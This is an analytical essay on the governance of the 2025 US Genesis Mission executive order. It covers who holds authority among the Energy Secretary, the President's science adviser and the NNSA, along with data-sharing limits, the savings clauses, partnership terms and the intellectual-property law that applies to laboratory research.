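# Governance provisions of the 2025 US Genesis Mission executive order

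## Before the order: the Energy Department, its laboratories and earlier plans for AI in science

The Genesis Mission (the Mission) is a US government effort, led by the Department of Energy, to apply artificial intelligence to scientific research. President Donald Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 by signing Executive Order 14363 (the order), published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order requires the department to combine its supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and laboratory equipment into one system, the American Science and Security Platform (the Platform), and use it on a list of nationally important scientific and technical problems. In the order's opening section, Trump compared the effort to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs.

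The order created no new agency and provided no money. Earlier laws and contracts therefore determine much of how the Mission works: the law on executive orders, the contracts under which outside organizations run the department's laboratories, and a budget law that Congress passed in July 2025.

### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written directive from the President, usually to federal officials. Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines executive orders. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), written for the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress, explains that an order has the force of law only if it rests on a power the President already holds. That power comes either from Article II of the Constitution, which covers the presidency, or from an act of Congress. Few orders on domestic matters rest on the Constitution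 alone.

The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills so that a strike would not stop production. The Supreme Court struck the order down. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had earlier considered and rejected seizure as a way to settle labor disputes. Courts now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will.

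The Genesis order easily avoids a *Youngstown* problem. Trump cited the Constitution and the laws of the United States without naming a statute, and gave most of the duties to officials who already run laboratories, computers and research programs under existing laws. Section 7 leaves every department's legal powers unchanged and rules out any right that a person could enforce in court against the government. If the Secretary of Energy misses a deadline, a company or university therefore cannot sue under the order, and enforcement is up to the President. A court can still review an agency's actions under an executive order and, as Richards noted, can set them aside if they conflict with a statute.

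Funding is the firmest limit on an executive order, because only Congress can appropriate money and an order cannot spend more than Congress has appropriated. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) lists this first among the weaknesses of executive orders. Six provisions of the Genesis order, including those on the first demonstration of the Platform, the fellowships and the prize competitions, apply only "subject to available appropriations", and section 7 applies the same condition to the whole order.

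An order also lasts only as long as presidents want it to. In 1992 George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the policy in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's order in 2009. Even an order that stays in force may not achieve its aim. Obama ordered the first step toward closing the Guantánamo Bay detention facility in his first week in office, and the facility was still open when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the record in 2024.

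Congress can give an executive order a firmer legal basis by writing its contents into a statute, and sometimes by less direct means. Richards described Supreme Court decisions that treated later legislation, including spending acts that referred to an executive order, as ratification of what the President had done. An annual spending bill can therefore affect the legal basis of a program like the Mission as well as its funding.

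### The White House offices involved

The order gives "general leadership" of the Mission to the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, here called the President's science adviser. Michael Kratsios holds the post and also directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The adviser has direct access to the President but does not run laboratories or award research grants.

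The president's science adviser coordinates federal agencies' research through the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level body that President Clinton created by executive order in 1993. Its committees bring together officials from across the government to agree on research priorities and common standards. The agencies keep their own budgets and answer to their own committees in Congress.

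The Office of Management and Budget controls them more directly. It assembles the President's yearly budget request, so it decides how much the Energy Department may ask Congress for. It also manages the drafting of executive orders. Under a procedure President Kennedy set in 1962, the office reviews a draft before the Attorney General checks its form and legality. In practice, the office first collects comments from the agencies concerned. Richards added that presidents have issued important orders without following these steps, and that the procedure sets no penalty for this.

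### Seventeen laboratories, sixteen of them run by contractors

The Energy Department's laboratory system began with the Manhattan Project, which set up Los Alamos and Oak Ridge to build the atomic bomb. The government hired contractors to run such sites partly because it struggled to recruit scientists under its own employment rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* gives the same reason for keeping the model today, which is that many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply to a contractor's staff.

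At a contractor-operated laboratory, the government owns the site, and a university, company or nonprofit runs it under a management and operating contract. According to a commission that reviewed the laboratory system for the Department of Energy (2015), the government is meant to set the "what" of strategic and program direction, and the laboratories to supply the people, facilities and management systems to carry it out. The commission discussed this under the heading "Rebuilding Trust", which suggests that trust between the two had weakened.

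The National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL) is the exception, because federal employees do its work. It is also a field office of the department. According to NETL (2026), its staff plan funding competitions, evaluate applications and manage the resulting projects for the Hydrocarbons and Geothermal Energy Office and others.

Each of the 17 laboratories has one "steward", the office in the department that oversees it.

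| Steward | Laboratories |
|---|---|
| Office of Science | Ames, Argonne, Brookhaven, Fermilab, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Princeton Plasma Physics, SLAC, Thomas Jefferson |
| National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Sandia |
| Office of Nuclear Energy | Idaho |
| Office of Environmental Management | Savannah River |
| Office of Critical Minerals and Energy Innovation | National Laboratory of the Rockies (formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory) |
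| Hydrocarbons and Geothermal Energy Office | National Energy Technology Laboratory |

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the nuclear weapons stockpile, is a semi-autonomous agency inside the department with its own administrator. A project meant to connect all 17 laboratories has to work across both NNSA and the rest of the department.

The department cannot manage a contractor's scientists as it would its own employees, so it influences their work through the contract. *Office of Science National Laboratories* explains that the Office of Science grades the contractors at its ten laboratories every year, and that the grades determine their fees and their chance of winning extra years on their contracts. The fees average less than 1 percent of operating budgets at those laboratories, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy*,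 so keeping the contract probably matters more to contractors. The department can replace a contractor and leave the laboratory otherwise intact, though incumbents often stay. For example, Bennet (2026) reported in *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory* that UChicago Argonne, the existing operator, had received a new five-year contract starting in October 2026.

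The department was already giving its contractors more authority before the order. In March 2025 Secretary of Energy Chris Wright directed changes to the rules for large construction and equipment projects. More approvals for projects of up to $300 million could be delegated, and projects between $300 million and $1 billion would face fewer independent reviews. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the results in *Efforts to Streamline Project Management at National Laboratories and Nuclear Sites* (2026). The Office of Science had delegated approval of 20 projects at nine laboratories to the laboratory directors, who are contractor employees. Officials expected the changes to save time and money. GAO thought that dropping some reviews could make cost estimates less reliable and let problems go unnoticed for longer, but it also found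 the changes too recent to have had a measurable effect. The department and NNSA accepted a recommendation to set goals for judging the changes.

In a second round in August 2026, the department cut back what it called outdated and duplicative requirements in the directives that govern daily operations at its sites. In *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), it promised to keep "rigorous safety and security standards". Independent reviewers had complained about the complexity of those directives for more than three decades, so the case for cutting them back did not depend on the Mission.

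### How outsiders work with the laboratories

Companies and universities work with the department under several kinds of agreement, some of which commit the parties to more than others. The order names cooperative research agreements and user facility partnerships without defining either, and also allows "other appropriate arrangements".

A *cooperative research agreement* (formally a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA) is a contract under which a laboratory and a partner both contribute to joint work and agree in advance who will own any inventions. The laboratory can contribute staff time, equipment and services, but federal law does not let it pay the partner.

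A *user facility agreement* gives outside researchers time on a government machine, such as an X-ray source or a supercomputer. Users who publish their results generally pay nothing, while a company that wants to keep its results private pays the full cost.

A *memorandum of understanding* is a statement that two parties intend to work together. It usually includes no funding and no binding duties, so a signed memorandum is weak evidence that work has begun.

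An *other transaction* is a funding agreement that is legally neither an ordinary procurement contract nor a grant, so many of the rules for both don't apply to it. Congress authorized the Energy Department to use such agreements in 2005. The parties can negotiate terms from scratch, including ownership of inventions, and the government can tie payments to milestones. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that has studied the Mission, considers other transactions very effective for moving quickly, but advised the department to use them only where they suit a program's goals. Their flexibility also makes them harder for outsiders to check, since two such agreements may have few terms in common.

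### Plans that came before

The Energy Department had plans for a department-wide AI program for science before the Trump administration returned to office. On 7 May 2024, Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk announced Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology, or FASST. He asked listeners to imagine a model like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry", according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024). That July, in *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the department proposed to prepare the data from its research facilities for AI, build more efficient supercomputers, and train foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) for scientific use. Much of this reappears in the order's description of the Platform.

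FASST needed a law to establish it and an appropriation to fund it. Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced the *Department of Energy AI Act* (U.S. Senate, 2024) on 10 July 2024. As introduced, the bill would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, though Congress would still have had to appropriate the money separately. It would have given the Secretary 180 days to establish the program and required at least eight AI research centers at national laboratories, chosen by competition, each receiving at least $30 million a year for five to seven years.

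Under the bill as introduced, the department would also have run a program to evaluate and reduce the safety and security risks of AI, in consultation with the Secretaries of Defense, Homeland Security and Commerce and the heads of two intelligence agencies. It would have studied alignment, which the sponsors defined as making AI systems "behave in line with human intentions". The Genesis order contains no equivalent program. Its safeguards concern classified information, cybersecurity, export controls and the vetting of users.

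The Senate energy committee advanced an amended version on 19 November 2024. AIP's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) records no later step, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. A smaller House bill, at $300 million a year, also lapsed. FASST had no funding of its own, and IFP concluded that it never got beyond planning. If the Senate bill had passed, it would have given the program a basis in statute that a new president could not simply revoke.

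Trump restarted AI planning from the White House with an executive order in January 2025. It directed officials, including Kratsios, to write the AI Action Plan, which was published that July. *Trump Plan Highlights AI for Science* (Zhang, 2025) summarizes the plan's research proposals. The national laboratories were to develop automated laboratories that scientists could use through the cloud, and the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation were to build secure computing environments for restricted federal data. The plan also recommended that the National Science and Technology Council set minimum quality standards for scientific data used to train AI. These proposals did not have the force of statute. Kratsios suggested that Congress could provide "statutory cover", but he was referring to the government's AI standards institute, which is part of the Commerce Department. The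 science proposals went forward by presidential directive, and the Genesis order cites the plan as a forerunner.

Only the budget law, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, put anything into statute. Trump signed it on 4 July 2025, nearly five months before the order. Section 50404 gave the Energy Department $150 million to clean and organize scientific data for AI and to start work on "self-improving artificial intelligence models for science and engineering" (APS News, 2025). Researchers were to access the models through an "American science cloud", a shared system of government, academic and private computing. The money was available only until 30 September 2026 (AGORA, *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404*, 2025). A separate item gave NNSA $115 million to speed up its nuclear security missions with AI.

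The two sums total $265 million, about a ninth of what the Senate bill would have authorized for a single year. But Congress did appropriate this money, and IFP traced part of the Mission's early funding to it. Most of the rest came from the department's regular budget. Section 50404 assigned and funded work but did not name anyone to lead a national program or require yearly reports on one.

### A change of name in 2026

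Documents written after September 2026 often use "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier ones use AI. The administration adopted the term that month for all artificial intelligence, including ordinary software, and the Energy Department now uses it in papers on the Mission. The law firm Arnold & Porter pointed out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the executive order adopting the term did not change the legal definition. Section 50404, for instance, still uses a 2020 statute's definition of "artificial intelligence".

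## November 2025: who holds authority under the order

The order divides control of the Mission between two officials. The Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, carries out the Mission inside the Energy Department and operates the Platform. The President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has "general leadership" of the Mission and coordinates the other participating federal agencies. The Secretary may choose a senior political appointee to oversee daily operations, and Darío Gil, the Under Secretary for Science, does that job. The table follows the official text in the Federal Register. The table's "national challenges" are the scientific and technical problems the Mission is supposed to address.

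| Task | Official responsible | Others with a part | Section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the Mission within the department and setting priorities there | Secretary | Senior political appointee, for daily operations | 2(b) |
| "General leadership", guidance and coordination of agencies | Science adviser | National Science and Technology Council | 2(c) |
| Building, operating and securing the Platform | Secretary | None named | 3(a), 3(b) |
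| Drawing up the first list of national challenges | Secretary proposes; science adviser coordinates an expanded list | Participating agencies | 4(a), 4(b) |
| Updating the list each year | Secretary | Science adviser and the Council, as consultees | 4(d) |
| Bringing in other agencies' data, programs and funding | Science adviser | The Council; federal councils of chief data officers and chief AI officers | 5(a) |
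| Coordinating new fellowships and internships | Science adviser | Relevant agencies | 5(b) |
| Setting up partnerships with outside organizations | Secretary | Science adviser; Special Advisor for AI and Crypto | 5(c) |
| Identifying opportunities for international collaboration | Science adviser | The Council | 5(d) |

Wright has the more concrete powers, because his department owns the computers and laboratories and has a budget for them. But those powers apply only within the department. Section 2(b) makes the Secretary responsible for the Mission "within DOE", and even there he sets priorities only "as appropriate and authorized by law". He can direct the department's Office of Science to set aside supercomputer time for the Mission, but he cannot direct NASA to do the same.

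Kratsios's role extends across the government, but he mostly issues guidance and convenes and coordinates agencies through the National Science and Technology Council.

Both officials help set the list of national challenges. Wright had to propose at least 20, and Kratsios then had to review the proposal and work with other agencies on an "expanded list". That wording clearly allows additions, but the order has no provision for removing a challenge the Secretary wants. In later years the Secretary updates the list "in consultation with" the science adviser and the Council, so the Energy Department appears to gain the final say.

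### Who holds the posts

Wright and Kratsios both kept their jobs through the Mission's first year. Wright was still Secretary when he gave the September interview in Heatmap's *Energy Secretary Chris Wright on Why Wind Isn’t Part* (2026). Kratsios was still science adviser and head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in November, according to Donovan's *What’s Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* (2026).

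Gil came to the department from IBM, where he led the research arm. The Department of Energy calls him its "director for the Genesis Mission" on the Mission's official web page, *The Genesis Mission* (2025). The order has no post of director, does not name Gil or his office, and lets the Secretary decide whether to appoint anyone. Gil was still in charge in late November 2026, when Wilkinson interviewed him for *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026).

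David Sacks, whom the press called the "AI and crypto czar", held the remaining post, Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. On 26 March 2026, four months after Trump signed the order, he announced that he was stepping down, Reuters reported. Sacks was a special government employee, a temporary status that limited him to 130 days of service. Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, reported that he had used up those days, though not consecutively. He became co-chair with Kratsios of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a committee of outside experts that can make recommendations but does not run programs.

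Six months later Trump had still not chosen a new AI czar (Gold, 2026, *Trump plans for AI czar languish ahead of CEO meeting*). On 4 October he gave the role to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who would lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). Trump did not explain what powers the force would have (The News International, 2026, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*). In November Clayton also became interim head of the White House cyber office (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*).

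It is therefore unclear whether anyone now holds the role in the Mission that the order gave to Sacks's post. Clayton's role has a different name, and the order does not provide for a vacancy. The practical loss is probably small, because section 5(c) makes the Secretary responsible for setting up partnerships and only required him to coordinate with the special advisor.

### What "general leadership" adds

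The order does not define "general leadership". Section 2(c) gives two examples, coordinating agencies and issuing guidance "to ensure that the Mission is aligned with national objectives", but introduces them with "including", so the role could be wider. On a broad reading, Kratsios sets the Mission's direction and Wright carries it out, while on a narrow reading, Kratsios runs the meetings between agencies and Wright runs the project.

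The rest of the order fits the narrow reading better. The Secretary does not need the science adviser's approval to build part of the Platform, spend the department's money or choose a partner, and he has no explicit duty to follow the adviser's guidance. Section 7 also preserves the legal authority of every department head, which for Wright includes authority over the laboratories' budgets and contracts.

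Suppose Kratsios issued guidance that put biotechnology first, and Wright gave most of the Platform's computing time to fusion energy. Wright could rely on section 2(b), under which he sets priorities within the department. Kratsios could rely on section 2(c), since the purpose of his guidance is to keep the Mission in line with national objectives. The order does not rank the two clauses or name anyone to decide between them, so the President, or someone in the White House acting for him, would have to settle the disagreement. If it were about next year's budget, the Office of Management and Budget would probably settle much of it first, through its control of the department's budget request.

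In practice, someone with no role in the order may act for the President. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* reported that Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, spent eight months directing the many agencies that work on AI policy. The article covered AI policy in general, not the Mission, but chiefs of staff typically handle disputes between cabinet secretaries and White House advisers.

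Accounts differ on how the science adviser and the Secretary share authority. In *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* (2025), Nuclear News expected Kratsios's office to provide "oversight" of the Mission and its research. That goes further than the order, which gives the science adviser no power to inspect or approve research. The White House gave the Secretary the main role from the start, describing the Mission in *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) as a charge to him to bring together the country's researchers, computers and data. A year later, the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) likewise said that the department "leads" the Mission "in coordination with" the science adviser, a smaller role for Kratsios than the order's wording suggests.

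Foreign partnerships may be another sign of the shift. Section 5(d) tasks the science adviser with finding opportunities for international collaboration. But in June 2026, Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* reported that the Energy Department had struck a $1 billion information-sharing partnership with Japan, extending the Mission abroad. Kratsios may well have helped arrange it, but Axios presented it as a milestone in Gil's program.

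### The Under Secretary and the weapons laboratories

Gil's authority over the Mission comes from the Secretary. In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026), he called himself "responsible and accountable for the success of the mission" and said that Trump and Wright had entrusted him with it. He said the effort was too large to micromanage, so his job was more to inspire people than to give them step-by-step instructions.

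At three of the 17 laboratories, he could not legally give instructions anyway. Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia belong to NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency inside the department. Under title 50 of the US Code (official text in govinfo's *War and National Defense*), NNSA's own employees answer to its administrator, or to the Secretary acting through the administrator. No other Energy Department official has "authority, direction, or control" over them. Under a separate subsection, the Secretary is the only official outside NNSA who can direct the employees of its contractors, including the scientists at the three laboratories.

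Wright cannot get around this by delegating his own authority to Gil. According to the Department of Energy's copy of the NNSA Act (2020), the Secretary may delegate control of NNSA only to the Deputy Secretary, who may not redelegate it. He also cannot easily move an NNSA computing center into Gil's part of the department, because the same body of law bars the Secretary from reorganizing NNSA or transferring its functions except in limited circumstances.

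If Gil wanted Livermore to reserve a share of a supercomputer for a fusion project, he would have to ask NNSA's administrator to agree or Wright to order it. The Secretary may also send officials from elsewhere in the department to review NNSA's programs and recommend changes, which would give Gil a formal way to make his case. The law also protects the exchange of technical findings between the weapons laboratories and the department, so useful results could still reach Gil's teams despite the separation.

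The order leaves all of this in place. A president cannot amend a statute by executive order, and section 2(b) only allows the Secretary to name someone to "oversee" daily operations. The separation matters because the Mission includes nuclear weapons work. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* lists among its challenges linking the design and production of nuclear weapons more closely and keeping nuclear materials from spreading.

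In November 2025 the arrangement looked unlikely to cause trouble. Nuclear News reported that Brandon Williams, then NNSA's administrator, publicly praised the Mission. But a future administrator who needed the same machines for stockpile work could refuse Gil, and only the Secretary or a deputy with delegated power could overrule the refusal.

The NNSA rules do not apply at the department's other 14 laboratories, and the Secretary has more freedom there to let Gil act for him. But Gil is responsible for the department's wider science research as well as for the Mission, and the two can compete for money. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, asked him about reports that his office was diverting research funds to the Mission, and he disputed them. The order assigns no separate official to judge that trade-off, so the decision stays with Gil and, above him, Wright.

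### If an agency declines to share its data

The Mission depends on data from across the government, much of which belongs to agencies that neither Wright nor Kratsios controls. For example, the Energy Department might want a large set of patient records from the Department of Veterans Affairs for a model that predicts disease, and Veterans Affairs might decline.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright cannot compel another department to share its patient records. Section 3(d) requires him to write a plan for incorporating datasets from other agencies "as appropriate". He can include the records in that plan, but the plan does not bind the department that holds them.

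Kratsios has a stronger claim to be involved, since section 5(a) directs him to bring agencies together to identify useful data and work out how to add it to the Mission. But he convenes only "relevant and interested agencies", so Veterans Affairs could decline to take part by saying it was not interested. If it did take part, the group would develop a process "in coordination with participating agencies" for "appropriate and available" data, and an agency could argue that sensitive medical records are neither. The phrase "to the extent permitted by law" appears three times in section 5(a), so the records could not be added if a privacy statute forbade the transfer.

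Under the same section, agencies that contribute to the Mission "are encouraged to implement appropriate risk-based security measures". The word "encouraged" refers here to cybersecurity, not to providing data, so even the protection of the shared data is partly voluntary for these agencies under this clause.

The firmest duty on other agencies is in section 4(c), under which participating agencies "shall use the Platform" for research on the national challenges, but only as far as the law, their missions and their funding allow. They have no matching duty to supply the Platform with data.

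That leaves President Trump, who could order the Secretary of Veterans Affairs to hand over the records if no statute prevented it, and could dismiss a secretary who refused. He would be relying on his general power over the executive branch, and he would have to consider one dataset important enough to intervene. Kratsios's main leverage is that he can ask Trump to do so. The Office of Management and Budget could also press an agency during the yearly budget review.

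Wilkinson counted around 15 participating agencies in November 2026, with more than $5 billion in commitments. A day later, the Department of Energy put the number at 20. The order does not define what makes an agency a participant, which may explain the difference. Joining also does not mean that an agency's data is ready to use. Gil told Wilkinson that preparing existing datasets for AI would still take a "huge amount of effort", and the order gives the agencies no money for it.

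### The savings clauses

Section 7 contains the order's savings clauses, which preserve existing law and powers. Most modern executive orders end with similar language, but the clauses still affect what officials can do under this one.

Section 7(a) protects the authority that the law gives to any department, agency or agency head. Veterans Affairs therefore keeps control of its records, and NNSA's administrator keeps his place between the Secretary and the agency's staff. The section also protects the Office of Management and Budget's role in budgetary, administrative and legislative proposals, so the Energy Department cannot cite the order to skip that office's review when it wants new money or a new law.

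Section 7(b) makes the whole order depend on available funds, so an official who misses a target can cite a lack of money. The order doesn't assign anyone to check whether the money was actually lacking or the department spent it on something else.

Section 7(c) keeps anyone from suing to enforce any part of the order, not just its deadlines. A citizen who thought the Platform's security was too weak could not sue under section 3(b), and a university could not sue because the fellowships in section 5(b) never appeared. But the clause does not take away rights that come from other sources. If the government put a patient's records on the Platform in breach of a privacy statute that allowed lawsuits, the patient could still sue under that statute, and the order would be no defense.

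Section 7(d) makes the Energy Department pay for publishing the order. It is the only cost that the order expressly assigns to anyone.

### Decisions that the order leaves unassigned

Under the order, the Mission is to train "scientific foundation models" and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The order does not assign anyone to decide whether to train a particular model, whether it is safe to release, or when to shut it down. It also sets no test that a model must pass.

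By default, most of these decisions fall to the Secretary. He operates the Platform, so he can presumably stop a training run on it. Section 3(b) requires him to meet security requirements, such as those for classification, supply chain security and cybersecurity. These mainly protect the system from spies, intruders and compromised equipment. A cautious Secretary could read "security requirements" to also cover what a model might help someone do, but the order does not require this. The safeguards Gil described to FedScoop in early 2026 also protected the system. His teams were using AI to attack their own systems and improve the defenses.

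The order sets up no board and gives no vote to anyone outside the federal government. The councils in section 5(a) consist of federal officials, and laboratory directors have no formal role in setting priorities. The order does not mention the outside advisory council that Sacks and Kratsios now lead. Mitchell says the council's members include Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. It would therefore not be a disinterested judge of a program that works with AI companies. The Genesis Mission Consortium, which the department set up in February 2026, let companies and universities take part, but it has no place in the order's chain of command.

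Congress has no role in the order either. The Secretary's annual report goes to the President, through the science adviser and the budget office. Trump could not have given Congress duties by executive order, but he could have told the Secretary to send Congress the report. Gil himself does not think the order is enough. He told Axios that the Mission needed more money and a bipartisan law to outlast political change, and in November he told Wilkinson that it could not succeed at the intended scale "without Congress making it their own".

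The order did not need to restate laws that already bind the Department of Energy, and Congress can hold hearings or withhold money whether or not an executive order mentions it. The Mission is also about AI for science. Section 3 calls for "domain-specific" models, meaning models for particular fields, and Gil complained to FedScoop that people overlook this: "it's AI for something — for science, for engineering". A national board hardly needs to approve the release of a model like GridFM 2.0, one of the first projects, which the department says is meant to simulate up to a billion electric grid scenarios in 24 hours.

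For most of the Mission's early work, this reply is convincing. It is weaker for biotechnology and nuclear science, two of the order's priority fields, because even a specialized model can be dangerous there. The classification, privacy and export-control laws that the order mentions offer limited help, since they mostly determine who may have access to information or technology and leave open who should judge a new model's abilities before anyone uses it. The order also has broad aims, including a "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization". If the department later used the Platform to train a powerful general model, the order would still leave the decision to release it to the Secretary, whose job is to make the Mission succeed.

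## November 2025: what the order says about companies, data and access

Section 5(c) is the order's main provision on companies, universities and other outside partners. It requires Energy Secretary Chris Wright to set up ways for federal agencies to work with organizations that have "advanced AI, data, or computing capabilities or scientific domain expertise". He must structure these partnerships to "preserve the security of Federal research assets and maximize public benefit". The section also gives him four specific duties covering standard agreements, intellectual property, outsiders' access to data and computers, and user vetting.

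In each case, Trump named the subject and left Wright to set the terms. Until the Energy Department wrote its own policies, most practical questions, such as who could patent a discovery, depended on existing statutes and contracts.

### The four duties

Section 5(c)(i) calls for "standardized partnership frameworks", including cooperative research agreements and "data-use and model-sharing agreements". A data-use agreement sets out what a recipient may do with a dataset, for example whether it may keep a copy. A model-sharing agreement does the same for a trained AI model. Standard terms save time, because each laboratory's contractor would otherwise negotiate its own. They also make it harder for a large company to win special treatment from one laboratory. But the Federal Register text only requires Wright to "develop" the frameworks, and does not require laboratories or other agencies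 to use them.

Section 5(c)(ii) requires "clear policies" on the ownership, licensing, trade-secret protection and commercialization of intellectual property developed under the Mission. These policies must cover "innovations arising from AI-directed experiments", in which software chooses what to test next. The order does not favor government, laboratory or company ownership. Holland & Knight (2025) told clients that the order required explicit policies, while A&O Shearman's *New AI Action Plan executive order* described ownership and trade secrets as issues for the Secretary to consider. The word "shall" in the order supports Holland & Knight's reading, but a policy of negotiating everything case by case might still count as clear.

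Under section 5(c)(iii), Wright must apply "uniform and stringent" data rules and cybersecurity standards to partners outside the federal government. These must include measures that make partners comply with classification, privacy and export-control law. "Uniform" suggests that a small university and a large cloud company would have to meet the same standards, which the university may find much harder to afford. The order also uses firmer language for these partners than for the federal agencies covered by section 5(a).

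Section 5(c)(iv) requires "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" for anyone who wants to use the Mission's resources. It does not specify whether officials should consider a person's nationality, finances, past conduct or planned research, and it provides no appeal for anyone they reject. A July 2026 clause in Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026) expressly rules out appeals against the department's foreign-influence reviews for one set of Mission projects. *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, noted that the order had not settled whether the Platform would serve scientists broadly or only fields with national security priority.

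### Platform security and the data plan

The security requirements in section 3(b) apply to the whole Platform, whoever is using it. They cover the supply chain, so Wright has to consider where a partner's chips and software come from as well as who logs in. The requirements must also suit the Platform's "national security and competitiveness mission", which gives him a reason to protect commercially valuable data even when it has no military use.

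Section 3(d)(ii) gave Wright until 24 March 2026, 120 days after the order, to develop a plan for bringing datasets into the Platform from federally funded research, other agencies, universities and "approved private-sector partners". A companion clause required him to choose the first data and models and arrange for tracking their provenance (where they came from and how people had changed them). Provenance matters for ownership because a model trained on mixed sources may carry conditions from each of them.

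The order does not require the data plan to cover what partners may take out. This omission is serious because the program is built on federal data, which Trump's AI Action Plan had called a "national strategic asset" (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission*). A company could gain more from a laboratory's unpublished measurements than from any payment, since its competitors cannot buy them. The limits on such use would have to come from the data-use agreements in section 5(c)(i).

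### Duties without deadlines

The order sets no deadline for the Secretary's four duties in section 5(c), or for anything else in section 5. Most of his other tasks have deadlines. He had 60 days to propose the national challenges, 90 to identify computing resources, 120 to write the data plan, 240 to review robotic laboratories, 270 to try to demonstrate the Platform and a year to report.

Wright could therefore bring in companies before settling the terms. PYMNTS, a trade publication, reported at the launch that the Department of Energy was already naming Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI among its collaborators. The department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* followed in December 2025. The order also required the data plan to deal with "approved" private partners by March, even though the procedures for vetting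 partners could come later or not at all.

There is a reasonable case for leaving out the dates, since policies on AI-made inventions are difficult to write and a rushed one could bind the government to bad terms for years. The laboratories also had working agreements to use in the meantime. But companies had to plan without knowing the rules. In December 2025 Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes "Genesis Mission" to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* advised clients to watch for guidance that would shape who could take part and what data and computing they could reach. The following April, when the department was offering $293 million for Mission projects, Climate Solutions Law (2026) told applicants to address for themselves how intellectual property would be divided and data handled.

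### The law that already applied

The main statute on cooperative research and development agreements is section 3710a of title 15 of the U.S. Code. Under it, ownership of an invention depends on whose employee made it. A partner may keep title to an invention that its own employee made alone. In exchange, the partner normally gives the government a free, permanent license to use the invention for research or other government purposes.

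If a laboratory employee made or helped make the invention, the laboratory may license or assign its rights to the partner. It must also offer the partner an exclusive license in a "pre-negotiated field of use", such as car batteries, for reasonable compensation where appropriate. The government again keeps a free license, and can force the partner to license the invention to someone else only in exceptional circumstances. These are unmet health or safety needs, unmet federal requirements for public use, and a partner's failure to manufacture in the United States as promised.

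The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 covers inventions made with federal money. The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) includes the standard patent clause under the Act, with some changes. The standard clause applies to any invention "conceived or first actually reduced to practice" in the funded work. Reducing an invention to practice roughly means making it and showing that it works. The recipient can keep title if it reports the invention and claims ownership on time. The government gets a free license and "march-in" rights, which let it require the owner to license the invention to others if, for instance, the owner is not bringing it into use.

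Bayh-Dole gives small businesses and nonprofits the right to claim title to their federally funded inventions, and Congress later extended that right to the contractors that run the Department of Energy's laboratories. Larger companies with department funding come under older energy laws that generally give title to the government unless the department waives it. *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements* (2026), a department directive dated August, lists these statutes. A company that funds its own work under a cooperative research agreement receives no federal money, so section 3710a governs its inventions instead. Parties to an other transaction agreement can negotiate a different arrangement.

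Section 3710a also bars the government from disclosing a trade secret that it obtains from a partner during the research. For new results that would have been trade secrets if a company had supplied them, the department can block release for up to five years, even if someone requests them under the Freedom of Information Act. It can extend this to 30 years if the technology needs that long to reach the market, and the statute gives nuclear technology as an example. These protections make it easier for companies to share what they know, but also keep publicly supported results from other researchers.

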